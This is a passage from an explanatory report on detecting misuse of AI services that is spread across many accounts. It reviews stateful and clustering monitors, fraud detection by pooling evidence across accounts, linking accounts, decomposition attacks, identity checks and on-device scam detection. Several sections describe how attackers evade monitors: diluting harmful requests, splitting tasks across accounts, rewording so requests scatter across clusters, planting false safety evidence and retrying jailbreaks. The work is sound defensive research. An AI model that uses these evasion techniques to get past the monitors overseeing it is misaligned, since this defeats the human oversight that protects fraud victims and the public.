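The next step is to keep a record of one user's separate conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). A good test needs questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split the questions up. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions survived the filters, along with some on cybersecurity.

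If a monitor reads only each user's most recent messages, an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out of view. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old, and asked a language model to judge them together. Only a more suspicious message can displace one on this list.

They scored each monitor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful user above a random harmless one (a coin toss scores 0.5). With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. With a much smaller model that they had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a user's record seems to help more when the model can reason about it. Diluting the harmful messages with harmless ones still raised false positives for every monitor they tried.

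The "harmless" users in this test also asked split-up science questions, but milder ones that leading models answer, so they are harder to tell apart from attackers than most real customers would be. On the other hand, the test assumes that the company can trace every message to the user who sent it. An operator with forty accounts would have forty separate lists, each with very little on it.

### Pooling evidence across accounts

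A monitor can get around this by grouping accounts around something they share. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) did this at Grab, a ride-hailing company in South-East Asia, by grouping accounts around the drivers who collect the money. A fraud ring can create thousands of passenger accounts, but adding drivers is much harder because each one needs a real identity and a bank account, so the ring keeps reusing the same few.

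In one case, fraudsters used promo codes to pay for fictitious trips with colluding drivers. Promo code use is a very weak signal of fraud, since honest passengers use them all the time. Blocking everyone who used one would have had a precision of about 16%. He and Loh instead checked whether an implausible share of each driver's trips came with a promo code.

Their method needs little mathematics. Suppose passengers use promo codes on 10% of all trips and the average driver has 100 trips. The method first adds 100 imaginary trips to each driver's record, 10 of them with a code, so that a driver with very few trips can't look extreme by chance. It then divides the difference between the adjusted share and 10% by the random variation expected for the driver's real number of trips. A driver with two trips, both with promo codes, gets a score of about 0.1. A driver with 400 trips, 360 of them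 with promo codes, gets about 43.

At a threshold of 10, the method caught more than 99% of the known fraudsters on a day near the attack's peak, with a precision of 91%. Raising the threshold to 40 increased precision to about 94% but missed about a tenth of the fraudsters.

A score of 10 would be practically impossible by chance if trips were independent, but He and Loh say theirs are not, because a ring's accounts run on the same devices and scripts. Even in quiet periods, ordinary traffic produced scores of up to about 30. He and Loh therefore don't turn their scores into probabilities, and recommend a threshold just above the highest score seen in quiet periods. A company with four correlated flags could do something similar by measuring how many accounts get all four in a normal month.

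The second Grab case is closer to cross-product monitoring. Fraudsters loaded stolen credit cards onto passenger accounts and spent the money with a handful of merchants. A signal about spoofed or shared devices, not directly connected with payments, led to seven merchants. All 81 known fraudsters who carried the signal were customers of those merchants, though 44% of the known fraudsters didn't carry it. Precision at first appeared to be only about 17%, because the police list used as the answer key was so incomplete. When the researchers later checked 20 of the supposed false positives, Grab had deactivated all of them, and the corrected estimate of precision was at least 87%.

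Most of the benefit came from grouping in both cases. At the strictest threshold, counting the suspicious passengers would have picked out the same drivers and merchants as the formula. Counting did much worse than the formula in a separate test on public data with artificial attacks, where large honest sellers could also be flagged (57% precision for users, against 92% for the formula).

This method needs a point where many accounts meet. An influence operation usually has none, because nobody has to pay.

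### Grouping similar sessions

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' 2026 monitor groups sessions by topic and looks for similar requests from different accounts that are each slightly suspicious. It does not require evidence that the accounts belong to the same person.

Suppose fifty accounts each ask a chat assistant to translate a message that places in a student fund close on Friday. (The researchers tested cyberattacks, not fraud, but the steps would be the same.)

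1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads each request in its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A message about a deadline might get 0.4, too low for anyone to act on.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The fifty translations end up near each other, even if some mention a fund and others a scheme.
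3. **Cluster.** The monitor compares the new embedding with the centres of its existing clusters. If one is close enough, the request joins it and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
4. **Escalate.** Either of two things sends the request to a language model for a closer look. The request may have a fairly high score itself, though not high enough for an outright refusal. Or the cluster may have collected enough moderately suspicious entries from earlier sessions, judged by the sum of its highest scores. The language model reads a selection of these entries together and either allows or refuses the new request.

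The third step keeps the monitor fast, because comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier session. The language model reads only a small fraction of requests, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The final model is sensibly instructed to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one, to treat the suspicion scores as hints and not proof, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities. Repetition within a session is weaker evidence because the requests may not be independent. For example, ten similar requests may come from one student with one homework problem.

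#### What it caught

The researchers hid simulated attacks on cybersecurity exercises among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They compared their monitor with the ordinary monitor from step 1 on its own.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
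| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels and was also quicker. At a hundred to one, the looser setting cut the researchers' measure of time to detection to 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor with a recall of 68.3%. Some of that gain comes from catching more campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign at its full length.

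The false positive rates are too high for a monitor that refuses requests by itself. Even at the lowest rate, 1.47%, it would stop 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Real attacks are surely much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. If a single campaign were hidden among those million conversations, the monitor would have a two-in-three chance of catching it. It could be more useful for choosing which clusters a human analyst should read, though the researchers did not test it for this.

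Recall was also lower with more harmless traffic. A clustering monitor's error rates can change with the traffic because harmless sessions also join the clusters and may crowd out the evidence, whereas a monitor that judges each conversation alone should have the same error rates whether attacks are common or rare. The researchers report that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large provider has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the size of the advantage there is unknown.

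The harmless conversations may also have been too easy to classify. They came mostly from software engineering and web tasks, which differ greatly from the work of penetration testers, the equivalent here of the marketing firms. According to the instructions given to the final model, the test's policy can block legitimate security work. The false positive rate would probably be higher on traffic that included many security firms.

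#### Two months of attacks

Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster that each request joined, which a real attacker couldn't. They could also wipe the monitor's record of them and start again.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, changes of wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that none collected enough evidence for a review. The researchers responded by letting a request count towards several related clusters at once. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster for too long and caused false alarms about honest users. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the final model only the most suspicious entries.

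Some testers tried to deceive the final model by planting false evidence that their requests were safe, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. To the researchers' surprise, it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. People looking for a working jailbreak tend to try many versions of it, and changing accounts doesn't hide the similarity between them. The monitor flagged more requests as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate of flagging rose early and then levelled off.

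The testers attacked successive versions, so the final design is partly a response to their particular methods, and a new team might find other weaknesses. The researchers say that the monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the pieces can still partly succeed.

### Ads, chat and agents together

The Yueh-Han study and both Brown studies used only traffic to AI models. There seems to be no public test of a monitor that combines evidence from ads, chats and agents.

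The closest work is CrowdStrike's, in which Drew and colleagues cover the user interface, the API and a tool for controlling computers remotely. But these are all parts of one security platform, and every user has a login that connects them. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payments company Ant International, combines a customer's transaction history with details of the purchase and the relationships between accounts and devices. An ordinary-looking customer may, for example, be using a device with a bad record. Starting from a model trained on one business improved results in another by 34.5% over training from scratch. This suggests that what a company learns in one product can be useful in another, but all the paper's data concerns payments. *PreScam* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a scam will develop from its early messages. It divides a scam into initial contact,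 engagement and termination, much as the kill chains do, but all its evidence comes from conversations.

Good results on model traffic might not carry over to a harm funnel, because grouping by similarity works when the pieces of an attack resemble each other, and the stages of a funnel often don't. In the invented course, the ad was about lessons, the translated messages were about fees and deadlines, and the agent's session was code for a web form. An embedding would probably put these in three different clusters, each full of honest customers doing similar things. The monitor might detect fifty similar translations from fifty accounts without detecting that the people behind them had also bought the ad.

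The Grab method suggests a way to adapt it. Instead of grouping sessions by subject, the company could group them by handoff, putting every ad, chat and agent session that contains the same web domain, payment account or messaging number into one file. It could then score the file and have a language model read the most suspicious parts, as in the last step of the Brown monitor. The file would show the mismatch between the lessons and the fund. Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination, so its false positive rate is unknown. The first false positives to check for would be marketing firms, because they put many clients' ads and pages through the same accounts.

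## Linking accounts to one operator, and the limits of linking

Putting an ad, a chat and an agent session into one file helps only if the same people are behind them. In the invented investment course, the four accounts have four different names, so the company must link them some other way. A wrong link can make an honest business look responsible for a stranger's fraud, and a missed link can leave most of the operation running after a ban.

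### What can connect two accounts

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. Much of the evidence behind them comes from research on web tracking and online anonymity, because companies publish little about how well they link accounts.

| Evidence | Where a company may have it | How reliable | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Advertisers, some API customers | High if the person checked is the operator, low if that person is a hired front | High, since it usually needs an official document |
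| Payment method | Advertisers, API customers, paid chat and agent accounts | High for small customers, low for agencies and families | Moderate, since the company already has it for billing |
| Device or browser | Anyone who logs in through a browser | Fair for a few days, poor over months | High, since most users don't know about it |
| Internet (IP) address | Every product | Low by itself | Moderate, since it shows a rough location |
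| Web domain or phone number | Ads, API instructions, translated messages, pages an agent builds | High if few accounts mention it | Low in ads, high in private chats |
| Tracking code | Websites behind ads, pages an agent builds | Fairly high, except for agencies | Low, since anyone can read it on the page |
| Reused text | Chats, API instructions, agent sessions | High for long, unusual passages, low for templates | High, since someone or something has to read the content |
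| Timing | Every product | Low for two accounts, better for hundreds acting together | Fairly low |

A company doesn't always have the same kind of evidence from each of its products. An API customer's requests usually come from a server, so the company has no browser to recognise until someone logs in to manage the account. A person using a free chat account may have supplied only an email address.

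Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is one of the few public descriptions of how an AI company links accounts. Three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic gives no error rate for these links. The case suggests that even well-funded operators reuse cards and equipment, though labs that didn't may have escaped detection.

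A verified identity shows only who passed the check. A reporter writing in the Taipei Times (2025) got access to several Meta advertising accounts through resellers, who stood between Meta and the person choosing the ads. The American who unwittingly ran political ads for PeaceData would also have passed an identity check. When someone uses a stolen API key, the verified identity and the payment card on the account both belong to the victim.

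Device evidence can go out of date quickly. A *browser fingerprint* combines details that a website can read, such as screen size, time zone and graphics hardware. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) describes how results have varied between studies. In 2010, at least 83.6% of fingerprints collected by a site for people interested in privacy were unique. In 2018, 33.6% of more than two million fingerprints from a French news site were unique. In another sample, half of the browsers changed their fingerprint in less than five days. A company that relies on fingerprints will therefore mistake some strangers for the same operator and lose track of some operators. Berke and colleagues also found that fingerprinting puts people on lower incomes at greater risk of being tracked. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, lists the effect on vulnerable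 groups as an open problem.

IP addresses have a similar bias. Many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. In *One IP address, many users*, a study at the internet company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed found that websites were three times as likely to restrict traffic from these shared addresses, even though a smaller share of it came from bots on average (7%, against 13.1% for other addresses). Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so a company that treats a shared address as proof of a shared operator will wrongly link accounts more often there.

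Tracking codes are better for linking websites to one operator. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) searched about a million popular websites for the codes that owners use to collect advertising money and measure traffic. About 90% of the sites with an advertising code had only one, which suggests a single owner. But some groups of sites that shared a code contained thousands of unrelated sites, because they had all signed up with an intermediary that required them to carry its code. The groups became meaningful only after the researchers removed the intermediaries and the weaker connections, and 61% of the remaining groups contained only two sites.

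Language models have made text much more useful for linking accounts, and more worrying. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used them to match profiles written by the same person in two different places. When matching users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, the models found 45.1% of the true matches with a precision of 99%, while an older method found 0.1%. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across film forums, the models found only 2.8% at the same precision. These results also assume that everyone has a match, but most chat users have no advertising account. Lermen and colleagues warn that when few people have a match, almost any guess is likely to be wrong.

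The models mostly worked from honest disclosures, such as a person's job, city and interests. A scammer's chats contain made-up people, and a chatbot may have written the messages, so their style may not help identify the scammer. A persona can still link two accounts if "Daniel" tells the same story about his career in both. Linking accounts by their text also threatens privacy. The same researchers identified at least nine of 125 scientists from partly redacted interviews about how they used AI, so a company that can link accounts this way can probably also identify some of its anonymous users.

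The invented course could be caught without matching anyone's name or card. The ad links to the course page, and the chat window on that page calls the API, so the page's domain connects the advertiser to the developer. The message about Friday's deadline contains the address of the payment page, which connects the translation account to the agent account. But a student who doubts the message may paste it into the chat assistant to ask whether it is genuine, and the student's account would then contain the same address as the scammers' accounts. The order of events helps distinguish them, because the adviser had to translate the message before any student could receive it.

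### How rare a coincidence has to be

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a theory for deciding whether two records describe the same person. For each feature, they compare how often it agrees between records of the same person with how often it agrees by chance between records of different people. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, calls these probabilities *m* and *u*. The likelihood ratio *m*/*u* multiplies the prior odds of a match, just as a flag's ratio multiplies the odds of misuse.

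Suppose a company has 100,000 advertisers and a million API customers, which makes 100 billion possible pairs. Suppose also that in 50,000 of those pairs, the same person or business is behind both accounts, usually for honest reasons. The prior odds are then about 2 million to 1 against any given pair sharing an operator.

Now suppose that an advertiser and an API customer have paid with the same card. This happens in 40% of true pairs and in one in a million other pairs, so the ratio is 400,000. Even so, the match raises the odds only to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, because there are so many other pairs. Of the 50,000 true pairs, 20,000 share a card, but so do 100,000 of the other pairs.

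A shared domain, found in 50% of account pairs with the same operator and in one in 100,000 other pairs, has a likelihood ratio of 50,000. If the two features are independent, the odds that a pair with both has the same operator are about 10,000 to 1.

| What the two accounts share | True pairs | Other pairs | Chance of a true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50,000 | about 100 billion | about 1 in 2 million |
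| A domain | 25,000 | 1 million | 2.4% |
| A card | 20,000 | 100,000 | 17% |
| Both, if independent | 10,000 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Both, if a tenth of the wrong card matches also share a domain | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The last row is there because independence is a bad assumption for this kind of data. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) calls it "strictly speaking, untenable" for record linkage in general. One agency that put 200 advertisers and 500 API customers on its own card would create 100,000 matching pairs, nearly all of them wrong. If it also hosted its clients' pages on its own domain, the second feature would add almost no evidence.

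A partial remedy is to calculate *u* separately for each card or domain. A card on 700 accounts is then much weaker evidence than a card on two, just as a shared surname is weaker evidence when it is Smith than when it is very rare. This reduces the weight of the agency's card without anyone needing to know that it belongs to an agency.

Different cards are only weak evidence against a match. In the example, 60% of true pairs don't share a card, so two different cards cut the odds by less than half. The 40% that do would come mostly from honest customers, who have no reason to use a second card. Operators who are trying to stay hidden will reuse a card less often, so a company that estimates *m* from all its customers will find fewer of them than it expects.

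#### Links, non-links and cases for a person

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that this rule sends the fewest pairs to a person for any two chosen error rates.

Even the smallest set of pairs left for review can be far too large to check. If the company in the example linked only accounts that shared both a card and a domain, it would still have about 110,000 pairs to review that shared a card but no domain. About one in 11 of those pairs would belong to the same operator. At ten minutes each, checking them would take more than 18,000 hours, mostly spent on honest businesses.

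Starting from a single suspicious advertiser is much more practical. The analyst compares that advertiser with the million API customers and finds, on average, one wrong card match. Each match still has a 17% chance of being right, but the analyst can check one or two accounts properly and leave everyone else's records alone. Linking therefore seems better suited to extending an investigation than to starting one by searching the whole customer base.

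### Merging strangers and splitting operators

A company may wrongly link the accounts of separate customers, such as an agency's clients, a family sharing one card, or the tenants of a shared office. It may also fail to link accounts that belong to one operator.

#### What a merge does

Merging separate customers into one file distorts any scoring done afterwards. For example, an agency might have 200 clients who all use the same four products. If each product's review wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts, a file that merges those clients will almost certainly contain flags from all four products. It would look like a multi-product campaign even if every client were honest.

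Merging also links accounts indirectly. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, software may group all three even though the first and third have nothing in common. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an account ten links away from the original suspect has only about a 60% chance of belonging to the same operator. Such chains can produce groups like the ones containing thousands of unrelated websites.

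In November 2025, YouTube removed the channels of a technology creator known as Enderman. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that, according to YouTube's notice, one of his channels was linked to another channel with three copyright strikes. Enderman said he had no connection to that channel. Another creator, Scrachit Gaming, said YouTube had banned his channel over an alleged link to the same channel. YouTube restored Scrachit Gaming's channel the day it looked into the case, and Enderman's channels also came back. It isn't clear whether a person had checked the link before the bans. A mistaken link does more harm under YouTube's rules because they also stop a banned creator from running or starting other channels.

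YouTube replied to the wider complaints on 13 November. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that staff reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned, upheld the vast majority of bans and overturned a handful. YouTube found no bugs. The review doesn't measure how often YouTube links accounts wrongly, because it covered bans for many reasons and only people who had complained in public. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* reports that several creators got their channels back only after their posts on X attracted attention. A florist who loses an advertising account because of an agency's card probably couldn't attract that much attention.

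#### What a split does

When an operator splits misuse across several accounts, the evidence on each account is too weak to act on. If four independent flags on one customer would give even odds of misuse, the same flags spread across four apparent customers, one flag each, give odds of about 1 to 1,000 per customer.

Splitting work across accounts also makes enforcement look more effective than it is, because the company records a success when it bans one account, even though the other three continue. If the operator opens a replacement, that account starts with a clean record, and a monitor has to build its case again. Anthropic saw this with services that resold access to Claude, where a new account replaced each one it banned. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking all its accounts to one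 operator would have correctly identified the reseller but wrongly grouped many unrelated customers with the labs.

A person whose account is wrongly linked to a scammer's may complain, but nobody complains when a company fails to link accounts run by the same operator. A company that judges its linking by appeals will therefore learn something about wrong links but almost nothing about missed ones, and could make its linking too cautious.

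### Two worlds that look the same

Better statistics can reduce both errors as long as the accounts share something the company can see. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied accounts that share nothing visible to the company. They looked at harmful programming tasks that can be split into pieces, each of which honest programmers also request.

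Suppose three accounts each ask an AI service for a piece of code. One attacker might receive all three answers and combine them into something the service would have refused to write, or three strangers might need the pieces for unrelated projects. If the wording, order, account details and everything else the service records are identical in both cases, the service can't tell from its records which one occurred, because the cases differ only in what happens to the answers afterward.

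Any rule for allowing or blocking requests has the same information in both worlds, so it must treat them the same way. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first world, and if it blocks one, it wrongly refuses an unrelated customer in the second. A more powerful model doesn't help, and neither do summaries, suspicion scores or a look at the draft answers, because they all rely on the same requests. For the same reason, a monitor that groups similar requests, such as the one by Brown and colleagues, can't distinguish one attacker from many customers by similarity alone.

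#### What protection costs

Sun and colleagues then calculated how many honest requests a service has to block to get a given amount of protection. An attacker needs every piece, so blocking one is enough. The cheapest piece to block is the one that the fewest honest users ask for. Let *D* be the number of honest requests the service would lose by blocking the cheapest piece of every harmful task, and *B* the number it is willing to lose. If attackers get one attempt and nothing distinguishes their accounts from other people's, the lowest possible success rate for attacks is

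1 − *B*/*D*

In their data, *D* was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests. A service willing to block 1% of them, about 114, could therefore stop an attack only about 6% of the time. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of honest requests.

The result depends heavily on how honest customers behave. If they keep returning under accounts that the service recognises, and attackers arrive under new ones, the service can stop every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of honest requests, all of them from newcomers. This advantage disappears if attackers can try again after a refusal. With 1% of honest requests blocked, attackers' success rate is 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

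#### The test

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse when asked directly. Completing them takes 365 separate pieces of functionality. The test also includes 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. A monitor could block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The ten policies they tried were no defence, eight monitors that a company could run, and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request would provide. None was both effective and within these limits.

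| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within the budget | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, a record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Knowing who combines the answers (for comparison) | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a comparison rather than one of the ten policies, because no service has the knowledge it assumes. It shows that the practical monitors lacked information about people, not content. Most could distinguish requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic, but they couldn't distinguish an attacker's request from an honest one for the same piece.

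Several of them had near-perfect scores even on that, but the scores fell to about chance without the 162 characters that began every honest request. That text was left over from the way the researchers had generated the honest requests. Anyone assessing a company's monitor should check for accidental differences like this, because the harmful and harmless examples in a test often come from different sources.

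These results describe a hard case, and nobody knows how common it is. Public data doesn't show who combines answers outside a service, so the researchers had to construct the traffic. With only one honest request for each of the attacker's, one practical monitor cut the attacker's success rate to about 40% on the first attempt within the budget, but the rate rose to 84% by the fifth. Attacks that need something few honest people ask for should be easier to stop.

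The limit also applies less to fraud than to code, because a scammer's handoffs usually connect the accounts, as in the invented course. An influence operation that copies text from a chat assistant into posts elsewhere is much closer to the hard case.

### What changes the result

A company can't settle the question from the requests alone, so it needs either more information about who is behind them or some control over how the answers are used. Sun and colleagues list several ways to get one or the other, all of which burden honest users in some way.

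#### Reliable identity

Identity checks make it harder for one operator to look like many. OpenAI asks some API customers to verify their organisation. Rimjhim Singh of *Business Standard* reported in 2025 that this takes a government ID from a supported country, and that one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted 20,000 verified organisations within three months would need 20,000 people's IDs, but the invented course would need only one, for Daniel's developer account.

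Some honest people can't pass identity checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists expired documents, damaged documents and mismatched details among the common reasons for failure. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers occasional checks on users in general, says the company can't make exceptions. A person without a valid document is therefore excluded, whatever they wanted to do.

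The case for identity checks is stronger in advertising, because advertisers pay to reach strangers and have less claim to anonymity. Regulators want *universal advertiser verification*, under which a platform accepts ads only from advertisers who have passed an identity check. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), internal documents obtained by Reuters show that Meta estimated checking everyone would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required. Taiwanese officials told Reuters that scam ads fell significantly after Taiwan made verification compulsory. They may be right, but some of the scammers could have moved to other countries. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the documents also show Meta thought it might have to pay as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses.

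ID checks are harder to justify for chat. People ask chat assistants about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and dissidents may use them in countries where asking the wrong question is dangerous. Checking every user's ID would attach a legal name to all of these questions to catch a small number of operators. It would make more sense to require ID when an account starts doing something that affects other people, such as running a persona that talks to thousands of them.

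*Privacy-preserving credentials* could ease the conflict. A trusted body checks a person's identity once and issues a cryptographic token. The person can use it to show a company, without giving a name, that they passed the check and don't already have an account there. This would limit the number of accounts per person, but an investigator wouldn't learn who the person was, and people could still sell or lend their tokens.

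#### A cost for new identities

A company can also make new accounts harder to exploit by requiring a deposit, imposing a waiting period or limiting early use. A refundable $20 deposit would tie up $400,000 for a network with 20,000 accounts. The people behind the invented course have four accounts, so they would put down $80, which they could recover from their first victim. Such measures therefore work against operators who depend on many accounts, but hardly at all against a small fraud. A deposit is also a greater burden for a student in a poor country than for a criminal with stolen cards. It reveals less about the user than an ID check, though paying by card still gives the company a name.

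Companies also need to discourage retries, because repeated attempts can quickly get past a monitor. A company could slow an account down after several refusals. This would most hurt people whose honest requests keep getting refused, and in the case Sun and colleagues studied, the company can't tell who those people are.

#### Narrower permissions

A company could also leave people anonymous but restrict what unverified accounts can do. An agent could design a payment page for anyone but connect it to a live payment service only after the owner had passed a check. That would stop the invented course before students paid for it. An honest shop would have to wait, perhaps for a day or two, but someone who only wanted a design would never have to identify themselves. Similarly, in security testing, an agent could be allowed to scan only networks whose owners had confirmed their consent.

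This does nothing about harm that needs no special permission. Translating a message about a deadline, for example, is one of the most basic things a chat assistant does.

#### Later verification

Some facts emerge only after the company has answered a request. A page that looked fine on Monday may have drawn twenty complaints by Friday. A company that handles payments could hold a new seller's first receipts for a week and refund buyers if the complaints turned out to be true. This would let more people open accounts without a check in advance, but honest sellers would get their money late. The company would also have to keep records long enough to connect a complaint to the account behind it, which would reduce privacy. A check after a week would also come too late to stop a break-in that takes three hours.

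#### Control over how people use outputs

Finally, the company can keep the output on its own servers. An agent might run code in a closed environment there and return only the results, so that nobody could combine the code with pieces from other accounts elsewhere. Any combining would have to happen where the company could see it, which would give it the evidence missing from the two identical worlds.

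Users could remain anonymous, but they would have less privacy in what they do and couldn't take their work elsewhere. Most developers use an API because they want the output in their own software, so few would accept these limits for ordinary work. The limits are more realistic for a few dangerous capabilities. Keeping text from being taken elsewhere is nearly impossible, since anyone who can read a translated message can copy it.

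## Encryption, privacy law and sharing with other companies

The most incriminating message in the invented investment course is the adviser's warning that places in the fund close on Friday. The adviser sends it through a messaging app, and if the app encrypts its chats, the operator can't read the warning. An AI company can read many other records, such as the ad and Daniel's instructions, but privacy law limits how it may combine them.

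### What the company cannot read

With *end-to-end encryption*, only the devices in a chat have the keys that unlock its messages. WhatsApp protects personal chats this way, and it has more than 3 billion users, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta announces new device-based WhatsApp tool* (2026). Meta can't search those chats for words such as "deposit", but it knows which phone numbers have accounts and which ads open a chat with a business's number. It also receives recent messages from a chat when a user reports it.

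The same protection can cover an AI assistant. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a way to run tasks such as summarising messages inside secure hardware. The phone encrypts each request with a temporary key that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can use. If the adviser translated messages with a tool built like this, the company running the model would have no readable record of the translations. OpenAI's best evidence in Operation "Date Bait" was text that the operation's staff had given to ChatGPT, and a system like this would have hidden that text from OpenAI.

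Some customers have agreements that keep investigators from seeing their API traffic. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, normally scores each customer's traffic for signs of abuse, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. A language model may then review flagged samples, and an employee may review them if the model's result is uncertain. But Microsoft lets approved customers with very sensitive data opt out of storage and human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate. A monitor can still check each request as it passes, but a stateful monitor has much less information to use if it can't keep the text.

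Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, and a scammer would probably struggle to get approval for them. But a scammer who stole an approved customer's API key would get the same privacy without applying.

A company still cannot see activity on other companies' services, such as anything the Date Bait staff wrote on Telegram but did not paste into ChatGPT.

### Scam Alert

A company can check encrypted chats on the recipient's phone, where the messages are already readable. In August 2026, Meta (2026) described Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature it was starting to test with a limited group of users.

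A user who turns the feature on downloads a small model trained on patterns in chats that people had reported as scams. The model checks incoming messages from anyone who isn't in the user's contacts. If a message looks like a scam, the user gets a warning that the sender can't see. The user can then block the sender, report the chat or carry on. Marking the chat as trusted removes the warning and stops further warnings in that chat.

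| Information | When it leaves the phone | What Meta learns |
|---|---|---|
| Text of messages | If the user reports the chat, or marks it as trusted and agrees to share the last five messages received | What those messages contain |
| Whether the model flagged a particular chat | Only if the user reports it | Otherwise nothing |
| Number of warnings shown | Automatically, at random times | An approximate total for many users |
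| Number of times users trusted, blocked or reported a sender | Automatically, at random times | An approximate total for many users |

Before sending the counts, the phone checks that the receiving server runs published code. It then sends them through an outside relay, which removes the phone's internet address. Secure hardware sums the counts from many phones, withholds any total that comes from too few phones, and adds random noise to the rest.

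The noise provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a published total can reveal about one person. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The system must satisfy

P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result from *D′* is in *S*) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε were 0.1 and δ practically zero, adding or removing one person's data could raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Meta plans to show users the values it applies.

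Meta also tried to make it impossible to send one person a special version of the model, one that might search for something other than scams. Meta records each version in a public log before release, an outside company signs it, and the phone rejects any version that fails the checks. When Meta tests several versions, each phone chooses its test group at random.

Outside researchers can examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to confirm that it looks only for scams. But scammers could also use the weights to keep rewording a message until the model stops flagging it. Meta is asking researchers to look for and report such weaknesses.

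Notebookcheck, a technology site, objects that the feature checks only people outside the user's contacts and so misses the most dangerous scams. That seems right for romance scams, because a man who thinks he has met someone will probably save her number. The feature would also miss a scammer who had taken over a friend's account. Meta described the feature without saying how many scams the model catches.

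Scam Alert helps the person being scammed more than it helps an investigator. Suppose 30 of the 90 students who reach the adviser have turned it on, 20 of them see a warning, and five report the chat. Meta would have five reports about one phone number, which it could compare with any ad that opened a chat with that number. It would count the other 15 warnings only in a total that it can't trace back to the adviser. Five reports may well be enough to start an investigation, but Meta would depend on students choosing to make them.

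### Joining records inside one company

Whether a company may read a record is a separate legal question from whether it may combine that record with another. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both.

#### The GDPR

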